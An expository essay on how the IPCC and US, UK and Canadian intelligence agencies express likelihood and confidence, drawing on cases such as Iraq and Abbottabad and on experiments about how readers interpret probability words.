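Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining Probability with Qualitative Degree-of-Certainty Metrics in Assessment*, tried to define precisely how the likelihood and confidence scales relate. They started from the 2013 findings on climate sensitivity. Working Group I gave 1.5°C to 4.5°C as the likely range, with high confidence, and called a sensitivity above 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence. But "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most about a third for values above 6°C. That limit follows from a high-confidence finding, so it should have high confidence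 too. Working Group I therefore seems to have both high and medium confidence about the same outcome.

Helgeson and colleagues resolve this by attaching confidence to the probability statement rather than the outcome. Authors can have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most a third. These statements are compatible because the second is weaker.

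The procedure starts with a set of probability distributions that might describe the quantity. Authors sort them into tiers, from the most plausible to the least. Here is an example with invented numbers, for sea-level rise at a port by 2100:

| Distribution | Tier | Less than 0.5 m | 0.5 m to 1 m | More than 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Most plausible | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| B | Most plausible | 20% | 72% | 8% |
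| C | Less plausible | 35% | 62% | 3% |
| D | Less plausible | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| E | Barely plausible | 5% | 55% | 40% |

The authors then build sets that contain one another, and assign a confidence level to each. Say that medium confidence goes with A and B, high confidence with A to D, and very high confidence with all five. For any outcome, they find the lowest and highest probabilities in the set and report that range, or the IPCC term that covers it:

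| Confidence | 0.5 m to 1 m | More than 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 70–72%, "likely" | 5–8%, "very unlikely" |
| High | 62–72%, "more likely than not" | 3–20%, "unlikely" |
| Very high | 55–72%, "more likely than not" | 3–40%, no matching term |

Each step up in confidence adds distributions, so the range never narrows. A team could publish several rows, and readers could choose the one that suits their decision. Someone planning a car park might use 5–8% for a rise of more than a metre, while someone siting a nuclear power station might prefer 3–40%. Both would be following Hill's principle about stakes. Editors could also use the sets to check whether a chapter's findings are consistent, since all should follow from the same distributions.

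The proposal conflicts with the 2010 guidance, in which authors settle their confidence before they consider likelihood. If they have already fixed the confidence for "more than 1 m", they can't accept lower confidence to get a narrower range. However, some teams already lower a likelihood when they doubt a model, and Helgeson and colleagues would have them do it openly.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a comment on the proposal, argues that no source of distributions would work. Published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly use only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or recent warming. Nobody who knew the rest of the evidence would believe any one of them, so scientists should combine them rather than rank them by plausibility. Distributions that take all the evidence into account would be suitable, but scientists have produced very few, even for climate sensitivity,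 and there is no accepted method for sorting them into tiers. The comment also rejects the idea that confidence in these sets corresponds to Keynes's weight of evidence, because a team can move from medium to high confidence just by widening the range, without any new evidence.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. They defend trading precision for confidence and blame opposition to it on an "overzealous Bayesianism". They also say that they never committed to one procedure for producing the ratings, and that the Sixth Assessment used a version of the procedure their critic called unworkable.

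The critic is right about Keynes. With no evidence, one can be completely confident that the untested coin's chance of heads is between 0% and 100%. The trade-off between confidence and the width of a range is still legitimate, since people are rightly surer that a stranger is aged between 30 and 60 than between 44 and 46. But a reader has to check how wide a range is before being reassured by the words "high confidence". For most findings, the practical objection seems stronger, because an author team that is short of time and has no probability distributions can't begin to make the trade-off.

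### The case for fewer scales

In 2017, Mach and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the IPCC's reports, responded to the confusion by proposing a simpler system. As Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe it, they would abolish the confidence scale, keep the likelihood terms, and describe scientific understanding as "limited", "emerging", "medium", "divergent" or "robust". Readers could then tell whether understanding was limited or divergent, which they can't tell from "low confidence".

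Mach and colleagues also wanted authors to generally give only a likelihood when they can give one. Helgeson and colleagues object that this would hide progress. The likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5°C to 4.5°C in both 1990 and 2013, and a likelihood alone can't show how much better supported that range had become after more than two decades of research. They add that if two policies rest on equally likely findings, a government could reasonably prefer the one with more evidence behind it. Giving only a likelihood is simpler, though, and one of Janzwood's interviewees thought that using both the likelihood and confidence scales in a sentence would mostly confuse writers and readers.

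The IPCC adopted neither proposal for its Sixth Assessment. According to Janzwood, it kept the 2010 guidance so that the new reports would be consistent with the previous ones.

### Does the scale make authors too cautious?

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues argue that the IPCC's language makes climate science sound less certain than it is. They counted 3,191 calibrated terms in Working Group I's 2013 report, 1,979 for confidence and 1,212 for likelihood. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". Terms from the ends of the scales, such as "virtually certain", never exceeded 8% in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. The researchers call this tone "remarkably conservative", given the overwhelming consensus that humans are changing the climate. They attribute it to the IPCC's own recommendations,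 the complexity of the research, and the political disputes around it.

The count doesn't establish that the wording is too cautious. The consensus concerns a few broad claims, while most of the ratings concern narrower ones, such as how rainfall will change in a particular region, and "medium confidence" may be right for those. Authors can also state their firmest findings as plain facts, which a count of ratings misses. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues list one such headline finding, that the net effect of human and natural influences on the planet's energy balance is warming, and it has no rating. Showing excessive caution would require evidence that "likely" claims turn out true far more often than their authors expected. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues want the IPCC to communicate the consensus alongside the uncertainty and to set up a working group for outreach, but they don't recommend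 higher ratings.

Better evidence supports the charge that the IPCC is too cautious about which findings it puts in its summaries. An analysis of deep-ocean coverage in 3,000 pages of six reports from the Sixth Assessment cycle identified 219 major gaps in knowledge, about half of them biological. It argues that the framework favours well-understood subjects, especially in the summaries, and so conceals potentially serious risks in little-studied parts of the climate system.

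Janzwood's interviews suggest how this happens. The guidance reserves low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, so these risks should qualify. But all the interviewees thought that summaries should mainly present what scientists know best. Space is limited, and one author expected governments to ask why they were being told about something the experts had little confidence in. An author who wants to include such a finding in the summary therefore has to argue for it.

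## How do intelligence agencies state probability and confidence?

Intelligence analysts had trouble with undefined probability words half a century before the IPCC had any common guidance. In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

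Kent then asked the other members of the board, whose answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had all approved the sentence without agreeing on what it meant, and Kent wondered whether the same was true of the 28 earlier estimates. A vague phrase makes agreement easy because someone who thinks an attack is unlikely and someone who expects one can both accept it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to draw up a table. They started with eleven phrases and tried to attach odds to each, but their information was too poor to justify such fine distinctions. So they began again with five levels of probability and looked for words to fit them:

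| Kent's term | Probability | Range this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

They reserved "possible" for important matters on which analysts could not give odds, and they banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct" before it. The IPCC has a similar rule for authors who know too little to give a probability.

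Kent noticed a problem with the lower half of his table. "Improbable" is the correct term for a 30% chance of something dangerous, but readers will probably find it reassuring. His only remedy was to use a few more words.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would ignore the definitions, and Kent admitted this. He gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for nagging people. Wark's companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

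In the 1970s, some US officials wanted to use numbers instead. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency asking why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence officers, the agency tried using percentages in 1976 for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources. It soon dropped the experiment, but the idea of rating probability and confidence separately returned later.

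### Gaps and overlaps

The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies.) Analysts must choose from one of two equivalent sets of seven terms. British analysts use the "probability yardstick", which the UK government traces to Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s. The current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and British agencies also use the yardstick when they assess how AI will affect cyber attacks. The table sets both scales beside the closest IPCC terms:

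| US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%; extremely unlikely: 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
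| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% | More likely than not: above 50%; likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Extremely likely: 95–100%; virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same word can therefore mean different things to different institutions. US intelligence agencies call a 40% chance "unlikely", while British agencies call it a "realistic possibility" and the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not". The British term is very close to the phrase that started Kent's campaign, but it has a published numerical range.

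IPCC ranges overlap because most of the terms set only a lower or an upper limit. The US and UK terms divide the scale into separate bands, and an analyst has to choose one. If she writes "likely", she also means that the event is not almost certain. She has to make a more precise judgment, but readers can see roughly where her best estimate lies, and someone can later compare it with what happened.

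The British government doesn't explain the gaps between its bands. They make sense if analysts estimate in steps of five percentage points, as the "about" signs suggest. Twenty per cent is then "highly unlikely", 25% is "unlikely", and analysts don't need a term for 22%. On the US scale the bands touch, so exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". By separating neighbouring terms, the gaps should also reduce arguments about borderline cases. The British scale has no term for exactly 50%, so an analyst who thinks the chances are even has to lean one way or explain herself. That may be useful if people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

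The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser reject this argument in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014). They argue that if an analyst says only that a probability is between 40% and 80%, someone who has to act on it now should treat it as 60%. So a word that stands for a range still implies a single number, but makes it harder to see.

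Their objection matters most for rare events. A reader who takes "remote" to mean anything from 0% to 10% should act as if it meant 5%. But the chance that terrorists will seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon this year might be one in a hundred or one in a million. Both are "remote", though they justify very different precautions, and the US scale doesn't go below 1%.

### Analytic confidence

Kent's table covers only likelihood. Analysts today also rate their analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis for a judgement is, as high, moderate or low. In the US, ODNI lets them base this rating on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and their understanding of the topic. British analysts use a tool with three headings: the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. Several independent sources with direct access would raise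 confidence, while a single source who might be lying or an argument that depends on untested assumptions would lower it.

The British heading for volatility has no real counterpart in the IPCC's grid of evidence and agreement. Analysts with excellent sources close to a president know a great deal about what he thinks today, but if he changes his mind every week, a forecast of what he will do next month may still deserve low confidence.

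ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence. The IPCC allows this, as in its finding about the warmth of 1983–2012. According to the National Intelligence University, senior US officials complained that sentences combining the two confused them. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told those writing the most important reports to separate the two statements, and ODNI added the rule to the directive in 2015.

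The sentence "We have moderate confidence that the government is unlikely to fall" can be read in two ways. A reader could take "moderate confidence" as a comment on the sources, or she could take it as further doubt and conclude that the government is in more danger than "unlikely" suggests. Kent had seen the same problem with "we believe it is likely". If "believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, a reader who multiplies them gets 56%, although the writer meant 75%. Using two sentences avoids this and leaves room to give the reason for the confidence level: "The government is unlikely to fall this year. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because two well-placed sources agree but neither has had access since the spring."

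The change doesn't seem to have ended the confusion. According to the university's paper, which uses information up to April 2019, the agencies agreed on the names of the levels but not on the criteria for them. Every agency put most weight on the sources. Some also considered the difficulty of the question, the assumptions or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The paper discusses whether the agencies should write better guidance, rebuild the ratings, replace them or leave them alone.

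### Three things that confidence can mean

Part of the difficulty is that one confidence rating has to cover several kinds of doubt. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence into three components and argues that each helps a decision-maker with something different.

*Reliability of available evidence* is how far a judgement depends on evidence about the case itself rather than on what the analyst already believed. A doctor may say that a patient almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease because hardly anyone has it, or she may say so after many tests. The probability could be the same, but only the tests provide evidence about this patient. Reliability matters most when a government has to justify harming someone. Courts, for example, don't convict people because they belong to a group that commits many crimes, even if that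 makes their guilt more probable.

*Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely well-informed people could differ about the probability. If the range is wide, a decision-maker knows that others may contest the judgement and has a reason to ask the analysts why they disagree. The range differs from reliability, because climate modellers with detailed evidence can still reach different answers.

*Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analysts expect their estimate to change if they keep working. It helps a decision-maker choose between acting now and waiting. The estimate for the untested coin is highly responsive, which is why a trial toss was worth paying for. But responsiveness also depends on what anyone can find out in time. Analysts asked whether two countries will be at war in ten years can only speculate, and another month of study would probably not change their estimate.

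In their earlier paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser thought that responsiveness was the only one of these that should affect a choice much. They now give the other two a role, mainly for ethical and political reasons. Hill holds that higher stakes call for more confidence, and someone who accepts this would let reliability affect the choice itself.

In an experiment testing whether officials notice these differences, 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College considered three imaginary decisions, including whether to launch a raid to free hostages. They read that there was a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. They also read whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether those analysts disagreed with each other, and whether further work could change their view. All three affected the answers, though the effect of reliability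 on support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness, the last of the three, had its largest effect on whether officials wanted to gather more information, as the theory predicts.

Even when the analysts expected to learn little more, officials were more inclined to wait if the analysts disagreed. Their average support for gathering more information was 5.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.3 when the analysts mostly agreed. This result is harder to defend, because it is not obvious what a delay would achieve if little new information is coming. The officials may have hoped that the analysts would come to agree.

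### Iraq and Syria

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and expanding some of them. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the search for weapons of mass destruction was fruitless.

The agencies had not explained what "high confidence" meant. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that it could have meant a probability of about 90%, or a probability nearer 60% with most analysts agreeing that the judgement was more likely right than wrong. Readers deciding whether to support an invasion would have wanted to know which was meant, but few people asked.

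The confidence rating was a mistake even given what the analysts knew at the time. Good evidence sometimes leads to a false finding, but the case for a nuclear programme consisted largely of circumstantial evidence, which analysts interpreted in the light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. That might have justified "probably", but it made the judgement depend heavily on what the analysts already believed. The State Department's analysts also openly disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Michael Morell, later deputy director of the CIA, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

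Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty and confidence. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007, though it didn't define the confidence levels either.

That same year, analysts told President George W. Bush that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls being sure it was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the other parts that such a programme would need, so he told the president that the CIA had low confidence in this judgement. Bush had said he would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided that a low-confidence judgement could not justify an attack. Waiting also carried little risk, because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon. Israel destroyed the reactor later in 2007.

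The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with "low confidence", and gives the example of an invasion tomorrow. The criticism is fair in that case, since invasions are rare and only strong evidence could make one almost certain. It does not fit Hayden's briefing, because a secret reactor in the desert is hard to explain except as part of a weapons programme. Someone could be nearly sure of that purpose on general grounds and still have little direct evidence. Reliability is also hard to rate consistently. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the evidence on al-Kibar as unreliable in one passage, and in another as more reliable than the evidence on Osama bin Laden's hiding place.

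### The compound in Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be living. His advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was there. The head of the CIA team searching for bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, and a few said as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that the discussion was producing "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50-50.

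Morell told the president that the advisers all had the same intelligence. He explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a recent run of successes, while he was wary of circumstantial evidence after working on the Iraq estimate. Sharing more documents would not have resolved the disagreement, because the advisers differed in how much they trusted this kind of evidence.

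Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should have received a single probability. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, their average is 69%. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" whose job was to attack the case, and leaving it out would raise the average to 78%. But the head of the CIA team had spent years on the search and may have been too hopeful. Either way, 50% seems too low. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama had in effect given most weight to the least credible estimates.

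Kay disagrees in *The Point Of Probabilities*, and thinks Obama's later remarks make it clear that he wasn't estimating a probability, but meant by "50-50" that nobody knew whether bin Laden was there. This seems plausible, because people often say "fifty-fifty" about both the tested coin and the untested one, and the president had no separate way of saying that the evidence was weak.

With a separate confidence statement, the advice might have been: "There is about a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. The evidence is circumstantial, and we differ over how far to trust it. We don't expect to learn much more in the next month." The last sentence would have mattered most. Friedman and Zeckhauser give three imaginary forecasts of what analysts might believe a month later, all starting from 70%:

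| What the analysts expect | Possible estimates after a month |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally probable |
| Small changes | 75% chance of moving to 80%; 20% chance of falling to 50%; 5% chance of learning that he isn't there |
| Possibly decisive news | 35% chance of learning that he is there; 15% chance of learning that he isn't; 50% chance of staying at 70% |

In each row, the possible estimates average 70%. They have to, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already.

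To see what this is worth, count a raid that finds bin Laden as +1, a raid on the wrong house as −1, and no raid as 0. These values are invented, and a real president would also weigh the lives of the soldiers and relations with Pakistan. Raiding now is worth

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

If the analysts expect nothing new, the president would order the raid after a month whatever they told him, so waiting gains nothing. If they expect small changes, waiting raises the value to 0.45, because he would call off the raid on learning that bin Laden wasn't there. If decisive news may come, it raises the value to

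0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

Waiting also risks bin Laden noticing the surveillance and leaving. If *q* is the chance that this happens, waiting for decisive news is worthwhile when 0.55 × (1 − *q*) is more than 0.4, or when *q* is below about 27%. If the news would change the estimate only slightly, the limit is about 11%. If no news is coming, any risk of losing him is a reason to go now. So three presidents who all heard "70%" could be right to make different decisions if they expected different news.

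Obama's decision followed this pattern. When officials first told him about the compound in 2010, he asked them to find other ways of learning who lived there. By the following spring they had run out of ways, and each week of waiting raised the risk of discovery. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. Since he went ahead even at odds of 50-50, a clearer statement of confidence would probably not have changed the outcome, but it might have spared him some of the confusion.

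### Scoring Canadian forecasts

Cases like Iraq and Abbottabad are famous because they were unusual, so they are poor evidence of how accurate analysts normally are. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian assessment unit had made in its everyday work over about six years. In Policy Options, one of the researchers gives the example of a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to decide on an offensive war in the next six months, where "very unlikely" meant a one in ten chance.

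They measured calibration, in the forecaster's sense, and discrimination, which is whether events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't. If a fifth of coups succeed, a forecaster who gives every coup a 20% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which will succeed. The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions.

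*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* then enlarged the collection to 3,622 forecasts. The researchers could score only 2,013 of them, because they could not convert the wording of the rest into numbers. Calibration was again very good, and the remaining error was towards underconfidence. For example, an underconfident analyst might say "75%" about events that happen 85% of the time, and "25%" about events that happen 15% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that the good results were mainly due to easy topics, and the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest.

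Analysts can also be underconfident, which is the opposite of the error in the Iraq estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention a suspicion that analysts hedge to avoid blame when they are wrong, but leave open how common this is. A warning may get less attention if analysts write "likely" when they should have written "highly likely".

These results come from one unit in one country. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, so they can't know whether they share the Canadians' skill or their bias. The scores also measure only the accuracy of likelihoods, and confidence ratings need a different test. If an agency's probabilities are well calibrated, its 70% forecasts should come true equally often whether it gave them high or low confidence. The low-confidence forecasts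 should change more when new information arrives. To check this, an agency would have to keep its old estimates and record how it revised them.

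## What do readers take the words to mean?

The Canadian scores show how accurate the analysts' probabilities were, but a reader may take a different probability from the same words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the officer who wrote this expected people to read it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

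### Thirteen sentences from the IPCC

The IPCC prints a table of definitions in its reports to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. To test how well the table works, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, four of which the researchers had altered. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

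One group saw only the sentences, while another could open the IPCC's table with a click. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one within it. Without numbers in the sentence, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when the sentence included them. The median estimates also moved:

| Term | IPCC range | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers in the sentence |
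|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, readers' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same, and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Some of the altered sentences may have confused people because they were double negatives, for example that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves will not become more frequent. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably aren't the main explanation for these results.

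Letting readers look up the definitions in a table made little difference. Without the table, only 6% of the ranges they gave lay entirely within the IPCC's range, and with it, 14% did.

Readers did notice how wide the printed ranges were. When the range for "very likely" covered five percentage points, their own ranges averaged 11 points instead of 23. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest that authors print a narrower range when they know more, such as "likely (66%–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80%–90%)" for another. This would give readers some of the information that Helgeson and colleagues wanted to convey with their nested sets.

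A later survey of the general public collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that every sample took the statements to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. All participants had the IPCC's table and, as in Illinois, some also saw the range in the sentence itself. Adding the range to the sentence raised the share of estimates within the IPCC's range from under a fifth to roughly a third for "very likely" and "very unlikely", and from a little over a third to between 43% and 48% for "likely" and "unlikely". It also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages.

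These are real improvements, but from a low starting point. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would fall in the range for "likely" about a third of the time, almost as often as the estimates of readers who had only the table. Even when the sentence included the range, most estimates fell outside it.

Some participants may have reported their own view of the climate instead of the authors' view. In Illinois, the answers did not vary consistently with people's attitudes to climate change. But *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) cites later research in which interpretations varied with ideology and political affiliation.

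Vague descriptions of events add to the problem. A reader told that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents is very unlikely has to guess what counts as large and abrupt, as well as what "very unlikely" means. Printing a number next to the probability word doesn't clarify the event. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define events as precisely as they can and to use probability terms mainly for unambiguous events.

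### Scales built from ordinary usage

Another option is to change the definitions to match how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues built two scales from the numbers that more than 300 Americans in the international survey had given for the four terms outside any sentence.

For the first scale, they plotted everyone's best estimates for each term and put the boundary between neighbouring terms where the curves crossed. For the second, they also used the lowest and highest values each person gave. They used these values to score how well each probability fitted each term, from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores and assigned each probability to the term that fitted it best.

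| Term | IPCC | From best estimates | From how well each probability fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The researchers tested both scales on British and Australian readers of the IPCC sentences. Between 41% and 50% of best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's ranges, even though these readers had the IPCC's table. The greater width of the new ranges explains little of this difference, because random guesses would be right about 25% of the time with the new scales and 22% with the IPCC's.

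The IPCC would still be unwise to adopt these particular numbers. On both new scales, "likely" starts below 50%, so an author could call a finding likely while thinking it was probably false. "Very likely" would cover both a 75% chance and a 99% chance, which often call for different precautions. These problems arise partly because four terms have to cover the whole scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges depend on how many terms there are and on whether the scale has terms for its middle and ends. A new scale would also change what the terms mean, so readers comparing two IPCC reports would have to check which definitions applied.

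Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases. They built new scales from the answers and compared them with the judgements of 27 British analysts. The better of the new scales matched 79% of those judgements, compared with 53% for the US scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgements were closer to the US definitions than to the British ones.

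The samples are small, but the participants were professionals who use such words at work. The US scale defines "remote" as 1–5%, but the probability the Canadians thought best fitted "remote chance" averaged 23%, slightly higher than their average for "very unlikely". They also used "very likely" and "almost certainly" as near synonyms, both at about 83%. The terms at the ends of a scale therefore most need a number beside them.

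### Likelihood and confidence together

The IPCC sentences in these experiments contained likelihood terms but no confidence levels, so the experiments can't show whether readers distinguish the two, merge them, or take low confidence to mean low probability. There is little evidence on this question.

The closest experiment is the one at the National War College, where officials took account of separate statements about the basis for a probability. But they read full sentences rather than a label such as "moderate confidence", and a change in an official's choice doesn't show whether she also changed her estimate of the probability.

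There is some evidence that people who write assessments confuse probability with confidence. Friedman and colleagues think many foreign policy analysts use the two interchangeably, and they cite the US intelligence agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The report included a table of probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence".

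The sentence gives a confidence level but no likelihood, so a reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or merely less well supported. Most people would probably read the confidence level as a likelihood. That could badly mislead them when confidence is low, as it was for the Syrian reactor.

### What bands cost in accuracy

Replacing a number with a band would lose information even if every reader knew the definitions and applied them perfectly, since "likely" on the US scale could mean 56% or 79%. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain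 date.

The researchers first calculated each forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, she scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its band and scored it again. With three equal bands, for instance, anything above 67% became 83.3%. The table gives the median increase in error across the questions:

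| Forecasters | Seven US terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The two bands represent phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. The three bands represent low, moderate and high confidence when analysts use them in place of probabilities. (Taken literally, this would make "low confidence" a probability of about 17%, which few analysts would intend. The result is better evidence about three-level probability scales in general.)

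The best forecasters lose most because they more often have good reason to give a probability near 0% or 100%. If rounding changes a well-calibrated forecaster's probability from *p* to *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the error that she can't avoid, and the second is the error that rounding adds. At *p* = 98%, the unavoidable error is 0.0196. With two bands, *q* is 75%, so rounding adds 0.0529 and her total error is 3.7 times the unavoidable error. With the US scale, "almost certain" has a midpoint of 97%, so rounding adds only 0.0001. At *p* = 60%, rounding to 75% raises the error by only about 9%.

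Friedman and colleagues conclude that vague language consistently reduces accuracy, and they recommend adding numbers to the words. Their results are strong evidence against scales with two or three levels, but weaker evidence against the official seven-term scale, which reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters. Forecasters could reliably use more than seven bands on only 42% of the questions, though the average superforecaster could use about eleven.

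The losses in practice are probably larger, because the calculation assumes that every reader takes a term to mean the midpoint of its band, and readers' interpretations in the IPCC experiments were often far from it. However, the forecasters answered an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the tournament provides no evidence on whether anyone can make such fine distinctions about events many years away.

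### The case for words

People mostly prefer to express uncertainty in words because words seem more natural to them. Defenders of words also worry about false precision. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend", and Mark Lowenthal asks in his widely used intelligence textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. In the tournament, skilled forecasters were less accurate on short-term questions without these finer distinctions, but Lowenthal's question is harder to answer where nobody has a record of successful forecasts. Barbara Mellers, who worked on the rounding study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", although she thinks vague phrases make geopolitical forecasts worse.

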